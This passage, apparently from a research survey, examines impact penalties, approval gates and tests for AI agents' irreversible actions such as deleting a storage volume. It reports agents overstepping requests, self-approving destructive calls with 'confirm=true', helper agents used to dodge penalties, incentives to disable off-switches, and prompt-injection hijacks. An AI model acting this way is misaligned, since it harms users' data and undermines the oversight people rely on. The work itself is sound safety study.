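| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the reward in two of the tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that the extra signal may have helped the agents learn, but they didn't test this explanation.

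Agents given a simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the four tasks. But they consistently earned less reward, and usually earned none where new cells appeared at random. For a storage agent, the equivalent would be a penalty for every changed file, including files that other people change.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP agents with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO agents, rather than 28% as many. Most agents were also trained and tested on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, but AUP agents caused fewer than PPO agents even when every run used a new level.

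Using more auxiliary goals made the results worse, although it had improved them in the gridworlds. A random goal built without the autoencoder nearly halved side effects in the third task but had little effect in the others. The penalty also doesn't prevent damage during training. Reviewers for the conference NeurIPS, which published the work, doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic settings.

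### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks method, also from 2020, starts from a similar idea: side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. In its basic form, the bonus for being able to do those later tasks is

β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γᴺ]

F(i) is the chance that the next task will be to reach state i, N is the number of steps the agent would need to get there, and β sets the size of the bonus. D is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't.

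This bonus gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues say the agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task reward, some policy would earn a larger bonus than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, the world moves permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent will prevent the change unless a future task is at least 100 times as likely to need state 1 as state 0.

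To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both agents set out for the same future goal, and the real agent gets its bonus only when the slower of the two arrives. If the second agent needs N′ steps, the last part of the formula becomes

E[γ^max(N, N′)]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future task needs the data on the storage volume. If the real agent leaves the volume alone, both agents reach the data in 2 steps, for a bonus of 0.81 before weighting. If the real agent archives the volume and needs 5 steps to restore it, the bonus falls to 0.59. If a scheduled job will erase the data anyway, the second agent can never reach it. The bonus for this task is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to block the job.

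Krakovna and colleagues prove that adding a second agent removes the incentive to interfere when the world has no chance events, but they leave the general case open. In the Sushi world, agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network interfered with the food in 64% of runs without the second agent and 5% of runs with it.

Like relative reachability, the method doesn't penalise gains, so it doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If the default policy ends in shutdown, the second agent can't reach any later goal, and the real agent loses no bonus by disabling its switch. A designer who cares about shutdown would need AUP's absolute value, which penalises gains as well as losses, or a separate rule.

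### Choosing λ and the auxiliary goals

AUP doesn't specify how large λ should be. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the designer start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well for the volume, because the agent starts to archive as soon as λ falls below 8. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked and 0.5 made agents more cautious, but at higher values they stopped moving. In the gridworlds, the model-free agent left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those values it never finished a task.

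Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or 90% of it for agents with neural networks. A designer can apply this rule without knowing in advance which side effects to look for. But the rule works only if a careful agent can earn nearly as much as a careless one. Archiving the volume earns only 80% of the reward for deleting it, so a 90% requirement would set λ below 0.44 and the agent would delete the volume. Lowering the requirement to 80% would make the agent archive it.

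Another approach is to derive the strength of the penalty from how soon the designers are likely to correct the reward. Turner and colleagues (2022) prove that if there is a fixed chance p of a correction at each step, the best policy weights the loss of attainable value by

p / (1 − p)

If the designers expect to correct the agent after about 100 steps, p and the weight are both about 0.01. If they expect to correct it after two steps, the weight is 1. The agent should care more about keeping its options open when it will need them soon. However, the proof applies to a formula that rewards gains in attainable value, which could encourage an agent to resist correction. It doesn't justify AUP's use of the absolute value, and such choices remain "more of an art than a science", according to the 2022 paper.

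The choice of auxiliary goals also affects how large λ must be. If the designer of the storage agent had included only free disk space and support tickets, the scaled penalties would be 0.10 for deleting and 0.05 for archiving, and the agent would archive only if λ exceeded 4. Units can have a similar effect. If the designer instead kept the original goals but measured free disk space in units a hundred times smaller, its values would become 1,000, 1,200 and 1,100, and this goal would dominate both the penalty and the scale. The threshold for λ would rise from 0.44 to about 1.76, although nothing about the volume had changed.

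Random goals avoid some of this guesswork, but the successful tests took place in worlds where most random goals depended on the things worth protecting. On a real server, most random goals would depend on log entries and temporary files. A more promising suggestion in the 2019 paper is to train the agent on several useful tasks first and keep the Q-functions it learns. An agent that had learned to restore backups and answer requests for old records would then receive a penalty for any action that made those tasks harder, and nobody would have to list those actions in advance.

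### Helper agents

AUP measures what the agent itself could still achieve, so an agent might avoid the penalty by having a helper cause the damage. In the simplest case, an agent starts a second agent and tells it to delete the volume tomorrow. The model-free version gives almost no penalty for starting the helper, because the first agent could still call it off. When the helper deletes the volume, the first agent is doing nothing and receives no penalty. Simulating the future solves this version of the problem, because the simulation shows that starting the helper leads to the loss of the data.

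It doesn't help if the first agent's own prospects really are unchanged. Suppose the helper erases the customer's volume but keeps a private copy for the first agent. The first agent can still pursue both goals that need the data, so its attainable values are 10, 10, 12 and 10. The scaled penalty is 0.05, half the penalty for archiving, and the task reward is higher. The agent therefore chooses the helper over archiving at every λ, even though the customer loses the data.

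Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, answers part of this objection by requiring any agent that another agent creates to inherit its creator's objectives, including the penalty for impact. A helper that would be penalised for deleting the volume has less reason to delete it. The rule works only if the designer can recognise when an agent creates a helper, and an agent can achieve the same effect without creating one by starting an existing script or emailing a colleague. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a helper with altered objectives will ever misbehave.

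Inheritance also does not penalise the private copy if the helper, too, measures only its own prospects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises both AUP and the future-tasks method more broadly for protecting the agent's own options. It proposes that the agent first rule out actions that do unacceptable harm to the people affected, then pursue its own objective using the actions that remain. This deals with the private copy directly, but requires a definition of unacceptable harm to other people, which AUP was designed to do without.

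### Penalties for useful changes

AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so it can penalise the improvement an operator asked for. Suppose an agent's task is to install faster storage, which raises all four attainable values from 10 to 15. The scaled penalty is 20/40 = 0.50, almost as much as for deleting live data. If the task reward is 1, the agent will do the work only if λ is below 2.

One reply is that the task reward is meant to outweigh such penalties, which still steer the agent towards the least disruptive way of doing the work. This is reasonable when the reward for a task is proportional to the change it requires. But an agent that received the same reward for every completed ticket would do the small jobs and leave the large ones. Penalising only losses of ability would solve this problem but would also give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

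A designer could instead exempt the changes that a request authorizes, which is how the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* separates side effects from useful work. The agent must still work out what the request covers. The language models in that study caused unauthorized changes most often when a request was ambiguous, but they also caused them in an average of 8.4% of runs on tasks where ambiguity wasn't the problem.

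### Adapting the method to language models

A language model that calls tools doesn't come with a Q-function for each auxiliary goal and often has no obvious no-op. The NeurIPS reviewers raised the no-op problem in 2020, and papers from 2025 and 2026 have replaced the Q-functions, the no-op, or both.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of agents' actions, lets a contract specify the no-op, meaning what counts as the agent doing nothing. An action has a side effect if it meets two conditions. It must change what is likely to happen to a listed outside system, such as a payment ledger or a database, compared with the no-op, and the agent must be unable to reverse it freely, at once and on its own, within limits the contract sets. Specifying the no-op gives everyone the same point of comparison,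 but the definition protects only the listed systems.

Nayebi removes the need for Q-functions by using the agent's beliefs about the world just before and just after an action. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of several auxiliary measures, each between 0 and 1. The baseline is an imaginary no-op that leaves the world unchanged. In his scheme, low impact ranks above the task reward but below deferring to people, preserving the off-switch and telling the truth.

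In this version, the penalty does depend on the probability that the volume holds live data. Suppose the only auxiliary measure is whether the customer's live data still exists on the volume. The agent estimates that probability as 0.005 before deletion and 0 afterwards, so the penalty for deleting is 0.005. If deleting adds 1 to the task reward, the agent will leave the volume alone only if the weight on low impact is more than 200 times the weight on the task. The frozen no-op could also bring interference back, because the formula counts anything a colleague changes during the same step as the agent's impact.

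Nayebi's results are mathematical, and he didn't test the scheme on a language model. He suggests computing the impact penalty from distances between a model's internal representations. He expects agents that use tools for hours to need richer training data, and says work is ongoing to extend the scheme to large sets of possible actions, such as writing code.

Overman and Bayati did run experiments. Their method keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces Q-values with scores from other models, called overseers. If qᵢ(s, a) is an overseer's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default, the penalty is

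Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. After each action, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the operator is willing to accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

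One test used text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored them for harm, honesty and similar qualities. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations.

| Game and setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
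| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| *Pendragon Rising*, no penalty | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| *Pendragon Rising*, 10% target | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| *Pendragon Rising*, always the default | 0% | 250.0 |

The violation rates were close to the target, and the agent kept most of its reward. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger model's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen level. These results are encouraging because the overseers didn't need to understand the whole task. But the absolute value is harder to justify here than in AUP, because an action the overseers consider safer than the default is penalized as much as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

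Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons. With λ fixed at 0.2, the AUP agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62, while an agent that adjusted λ caused harm on 22.9% and earned 70. In sample runs, the adjusting agent did less harm than AUP in summer, when animals were common, and more in winter, when it was less cautious.

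An adjustable λ suits frequent, minor harm better than the loss of an only copy, because the method learns from the harm it is trying to limit. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. Their guarantee shows why. After n actions, the total loss is at most

αn + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value at which the agent always chooses the default. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 volumes with α = 0.001, η = 0.1 and λ̄ = 2. Starting from λ₀ = 0, the guarantee allows up to 22 losses of live data. Starting from λ₀ = 2 lowers the limit to 2.

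Even the limit of 2 depends on the operator discovering each loss before the agent handles the next volume. If discovery can be delayed by up to D volumes, the limit rises by D. For example, if an owner didn't miss an old archive until the agent had handled another 500 volumes, the guarantee would allow 502 losses out of 1,000.

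## Putting an approval gate in front of tool calls

An impact penalty changes which actions an agent prefers, but it doesn't stop an agent that still prefers a harmful action. An approval gate gives the operator another chance to stop it, and the gate works the same way however the developer trained the model.

Suppose the storage agent has just written the command to delete the volume. The operator could be relying on an instruction to consider whether the deletion is reversible, a plan for repairing the damage, software that blocks calls with no known way to undo them, or a person who must approve the call. The software and the person can stop the deletion. The instruction works only if the agent follows it, and the repair plan starts only after the deletion has run.

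### Written instructions

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in the agent's prompt, such as "Before you change anything, consider whether you could undo it and who else it would affect." *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that uses written guidance as the first of five safety layers. The other four hide tools the agent doesn't need, ask the user for approval, reject commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, and run checks the user has written. Agents tend to follow instructions less closely as a session gets longer, so OpenDev repeats the relevant ones just before the agent makes a decision.

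Explicit instructions can work very well. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some production passwords. When the prompt said what the agent was allowed to touch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, never went beyond it. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs on the same tasks. But users rarely write one.

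How often agents overstepped also depended heavily on the software around the model. Across 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a program that tends to ask before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three programs that are more permissive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program.

Instructions can also conflict. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to let people download files without logging in. The agent noted in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it planned to pause and reconsider. The benchmark's analysis found that instructions to keep working until a task is done can override such a decision.

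*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) argues that the final safeguard shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It suggests that the operating system intercept commands such as bulk deletions and either block them or require outside confirmation. It also recommends giving agents a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, so that asking is as easy as acting.

### Compensation plans

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a way to manage long jobs that a database can't treat as a single all-or-nothing change. A saga divides the job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

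A storage agent could move a customer's data to a cheaper disk in this way:

1. Copy the data to the new disk. To compensate, delete the copy.
2. Point the customer's application at the new disk. To compensate, point it back at the old one.
3. Delete the old disk. Nothing compensates for this unless the new copy is complete.

If the application fails after step 2, the agent can return to the old disk and lose only some time. The deletion comes last because the agent needs the old disk to recover from a failure in any earlier step.

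Kang and colleagues describe two systems that apply this idea to language models. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, logs its actions and reverses a group of them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse.

Compensation usually repairs only part of the damage from a mistake. When Zhai and colleagues changed the instructions partway through a task, agents that ignored the change scored 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, agents that compensated and replanned scored 3.07, and agents that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79. Compensation closed about 60% of the gap. With a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, agents that compensated scored only 0.03 points higher than agents that accepted the new instructions without repairing anything.

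A designer can also combine compensation with approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods in a system where, if the approver blocks a command, the system rolls it back and gives the agent the reason. The approver can therefore judge a command by what it changed instead of by its text. This approach suits files in an isolated workspace, but not emails or payments.

### How POLAR decides

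Kang and colleagues' POLAR blocks a tool call unless it can find a way to recover from the call's effects. Beforehand, someone who knows the tools writes rules for recovering from each tool's effects. The rules fall into five tiers, and w is the writer's confidence in a rule, from 0 to 1.

| Tier | Effect of the call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
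| T3 | Another tool makes up for it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | It reaches the outside world, as an email does | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR goes through four steps:

1. It works out the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, without relying on the model's own account.
2. It takes the proposed calls in reverse order and looks for a way to undo each one.
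3. It gives the whole undo sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. If no complete sequence scores at least 0.80, it blocks the change and replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

Suppose the agent proposes to copy the storage volume and then delete the original. Copying scores 1 because deleting the copy would reverse it exactly. Restoring from the copy would make up for the deletion. If the rule's writer has a confidence of 0.95 and puts the loss at 0.10, the deletion scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence also scores 0.855, and POLAR allows it. Deletion without a copy scores 0, so POLAR blocks it.

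The outcome depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If the writer put the loss at 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block archiving too. In tests on airline tasks with a threshold of 0.80, POLAR had an acceptable way to recover from 36.6% of the decisions examined. That share would have been 100% at a threshold of 0.50 and 17.6% at 0.85.

Because a plan is scored by its weakest step, one unrecoverable action is enough to block it. But the score doesn't fall just because a plan gets longer. Ten steps that each score 0.81 pass just as one would. If those scores were independent probabilities that each undo step would work, the chance of all ten working would be only about 12%. POLAR's scores aren't meant as probabilities, but an operator who approves long plans should still worry about risk accumulating across steps.

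POLAR also doesn't test the undo sequence before approving a call. If the rules include a way to cancel a booking but omit the confirmation email that the booking sends, POLAR can approve a booking it should have blocked.

### Testing POLAR on customer service

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They ran six models 150 times in each setting, with and without POLAR, and compared the average task reward.

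| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

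The reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. This isn't encouraging for operators of more capable agents, although six models are too few to establish a trend. Some averages are less reliable because technical errors ended many runs, including more than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's retail runs.

POLAR probably did badly in retail because it blocked actions that customers had asked for. Its rules treat returns and exchanges as effects on the outside world and score them 0. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked returns of delivered items 150 times.

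Task reward measures how well the agent completed the customer's task, not how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful, and the log doesn't distinguish a block that stopped a harmful cancellation from one that stopped a legitimate refund. The reward could also rise simply because a weak agent made fewer changes of any kind.

Another experiment supports this last explanation. The airline rules contain no exact reversals, so when Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to tier T1, it refused nearly every change. This restricted version raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. On these tasks, searching for an undo sequence had no measurable advantage over refusing almost everything. A simpler gate modelled on sagas also raised the four weaker models' rewards on airline tasks, by 0.03 to 0.11.

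POLAR can ask the user for confirmation instead of refusing, which seems better suited to returns and exchanges. Kang and colleagues didn't publish a comparison because their saved results for this version were inconsistent. Its consent check also needs work, because it searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" and "please", so a polite question could count as permission.

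### Taking the session into account

POLAR checks whether a change is recoverable, but the danger of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening an outside web address is usually harmless, but if the agent has just read customer records, the address could send some of that data to whoever runs the site.

Waghmare and Sufi added a *session guard* to their R0 to R4 classes to address this problem. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send information out as irreversible. It requires approval for these calls unless the operator has already approved the destination.

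Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when the guard would have asked for approval. In 949 of these runs, experimenters had planted instructions in the data the agent read, a common way to hijack an agent. The other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

| Rule for asking | Harmful actions covered, out of 29 | Approval points in benign runs |
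|---|---:|---:|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard covered 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and triggered only nine more approval requests in benign runs. But it covered those 11 only because it treats a web visit as a possible way to send data out. The result is therefore good evidence for checking web visits but much weaker evidence for session tracking in general.

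Both rules would also interrupt people often, averaging about 1.6 approval points per benign run. Only 119 of the 770 benign runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without an approval prompt under the session guard.

A replay can't show what would have happened after an approval prompt. The recording continues as if nobody had interrupted, but a live agent might have stopped, asked a question or tried another route, so some later approval points might never have arisen. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful action, so "covered" means only that the guard would have requested approval.

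Waghmare and Sufi also tried skipping the prompt when the software could save a private copy of a file before the agent added to it. This removed 15 approval points, and all 15 files could be restored in the simulation. Only one of the 15 approval points was in a benign run, so an operator who removes prompts for reversible changes may stop reviewing unwanted ones.

### Which tools and applications ask

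Many agents have no gate. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines software that uses the Model Context Protocol. A server provides the tools, and a host application, such as a chat program, runs the model and passes on its calls. Either can prompt the user for confirmation before a destructive call.

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official list of servers. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. Another 8.9% have a confirmation that the model can satisfy itself, for example by adding "confirm=true" to its call. In one set of tests, a DeepSeek model added this setting on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

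By default, 16 of 25 popular open-source applications have no approval step. None of the 16 developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined has one either. Most hosts also ignore the server's "destructive" hint. OpenHands is among the applications without an approval step, which suggests that its good results in Qu and colleagues' tests came from an agent that often asked even though nothing forced it to.

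Makers of servers and makers of applications often expect each other's software to ask the user for confirmation. The maker of one mapping server left its confirmation off by default on the grounds that applications already check destructive calls. A database server in the survey asks for confirmation before deleting a whole database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't show the question to the user.

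The survey paired each destructive tool with each application and worked out what would happen by default. It then estimated the effect of changing the defaults.

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Destructive tool refuses to run | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current settings | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Applications always relay a server's question | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
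| Applications ask unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Requiring approval unless a tool is marked safe would cover most destructive tools, but also most harmless ones. The 82.6% applies to tools that the survey's screening software wrongly flagged as destructive. The 5.4% that would still run without approval are destructive tools that their makers marked as safe. The true share is probably higher than 5.4%, because the screening software missed many destructive tools.

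These percentages count combinations of tools and applications, not users or calls, so a rarely used application counts as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share of combinations without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%.

### What people do with prompts

More prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the software replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

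The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own data. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated check. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated prompts make people less careful. It is just as worrying that most testers missed the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts.

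If people caught 13.6% of the harmful actions in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a guard that sent all 29 to a person for approval would stop about four.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence from 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. But reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which fits declining attention better.

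According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file.

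*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the agent to decide alone next time, since the user may just be tired or in a hurry. It suggests that prompts show whether the action can be undone. For the storage volume, "Delete 500 GB; no copy exists; last used by the payroll server" would be much more useful than a command containing an identifier.

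It may also help to ask users to approve whole plans instead of individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. These figures don't show that users would catch more dangers, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Users can also set rules in advance for each type of consequence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this approach with prompts during the task. Experienced users may prefer to supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works for a long coding task that is going wrong, but not for deleting a volume, because a single command can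 do that before the user has time to step in.

### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each risky call. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

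Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a call. A fast first check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reviews them. In an earlier test, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

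In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting its history. Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing careful human review of important systems with the classifier.

Results from outside the company are less favorable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites testing in which the classifier missed up to 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions were of a type it never checked. The miss rate depends on which actions the testers choose, so operators should measure it on the actions that matter in their systems.

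Automated approval reduces interruptions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar classifier, reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Most blocks don't reach the user because the agent receives an explanation and can try something safer.

An agent refused permission to delete a volume might make a copy before trying again, but it might also erase the same data with a different command. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A gate for the storage task needs to cover every tool that can destroy the data, including those that overwrite or reformat a disk.

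### A gate for the storage volume

A classifier that catches 89% of clearly dangerous commands may not help much with the storage volume. The command to delete it is the same whether the data is live or unneeded, and the conversation may not show which it is. The classifier would then have to block both deletions or allow both.

The table compares other gates, assuming that the agent would otherwise delete the volume. As before, asking the owner subtracts 3 units.

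| Gate | Expected value |
|---|---:|
| None | 4.95 |
| Veto on every deletion | 0 |
| Veto unless a usable copy exists | 7.86 |
| Prompt to an owner who catches every mistake | 6.95 |
| Prompt to an owner who catches 13.6% of mistakes | 2.63 |

A prompt that the owner barely reads is worse than no gate in this example, because it causes delay and prevents few losses. If asking costs c units and the owner catches a share k of the mistakes, the prompt is better than no gate only when

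5k > c

If c is 3, a prompt is worthwhile only when the owner catches more than 60% of the mistakes. If the owner catches 13.6% of them, c has to be below 0.68, which might be true of a quick click but not of a question that holds up the work for a day.

The veto that requires a copy does best because the software only has to confirm that a complete, restorable copy exists. This check doesn't rely on anyone's attention or on a guess about whether the data is live. The operator can then reserve prompts for volumes that the agent can't copy, and the owner is more likely to read a prompt that rarely appears.

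## Testing how an agent treats irreversible actions

The veto that requires a restorable copy does best in the payoff table, but the table assumes that the agent and the gate behave as intended. A tester can check that assumption by giving the agent volumes whose contents the tester knows, but a single score is not enough to assess the result.

### What to measure

Suppose the tester prepares 50 volumes that hold live data and 50 that are unneeded. The table shows how five simple policies would do if the owner always answered correctly.

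| Policy | Live volumes lost | Unneeded volumes cleared | Questions asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete everything | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Leave everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Archive everything; all copies work | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Archive everything; a tenth of copies are unusable | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Leaving everything and deleting everything can each look perfect on a single measure. The two archiving policies look the same until somebody tries to restore the copies. A tester therefore needs at least five measures:

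- *Unwarranted irreversible actions*: deletions without a usable copy, the owner's approval or strong evidence that nobody needs the data.
- *Tasks completed*: unneeded volumes that the agent cleared.
- *Needless refusals*: volumes that the agent left in place although it had a safe way to clear them.
- *Questions asked*: how many, and how often the answer changed what the agent did.
- *Recovery*: the share of archived volumes that the tester could fully restore.

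A test should count an unwarranted deletion as a failure even if the volume turns out to be unneeded. An agent that deletes ordinary volumes without checking loses needed data only once in 200 deletions, so a test that counts only lost data will usually miss the fault. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by auditing the agent's tool calls for actions outside the request.

To measure recovery, the tester has to list in advance what should come back, then restore the earlier state and compare it with the list. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, a page saved only the first edit to a draft. Reopening the page brought back that early version in all three browsers, so a check that only looked for text would have recorded a success. In SQLite, dropping one kind of newly created table left an empty internal table behind. Most applications could probably ignore this, but the tester should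 decide whether it matters before seeing the results.

The tests should also include failed backups. When Waghmare and Sufi made it impossible to save a file's earlier state, their software correctly withheld the edit for all four test files.

### How many runs a test needs

If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

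upper bound ≈ 3/n

It takes about 600 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. An agent that deletes every volume fails 1 time in 200, so it has about a 5% chance of getting through 600 ordinary volumes without a loss.

At a failure rate of 1 in 200, the average loss is 5 units per volume, which is half the value of clearing an unneeded one. At 1 in 10,000, the average loss falls to 0.1 units. An operator with thousands of volumes has good reason to want the lower rate, but would struggle to set up the 30,000 realistic runs needed to test for it.

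A tester can get by with far fewer runs by using only live volumes to measure losses. After 60 clean runs, the chance that the agent destroys a live volume is below about 5%. If 0.5% of the operator's volumes are live, the overall failure rate is below

0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000. Getting the same bound from ordinary volumes would take 12,000 runs. But the calculation requires the 0.5% to be right and the test volumes to be as hard to recognize as real ones. A volume labelled "production database" is too easy. The tester also still needs unneeded volumes to measure needless refusals.

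Choosing between archiving and asking the owner can take even fewer runs. Archiving is better if fewer than about 19% of copies are unusable. If 15 copies picked at random all restore successfully, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that threshold.

A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 200 would then take about 950 runs. If the developer fixes the fault, the count should start again from zero with new scenarios, since the fix may work only on the old ones.

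Repeating a scenario doesn't add as much evidence as writing a new one. Suppose a tester runs 60 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If the agent does the same thing every time in a given scenario, the test has only 60 independent results, and the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 0.5%.

### From emulated tools to working computers

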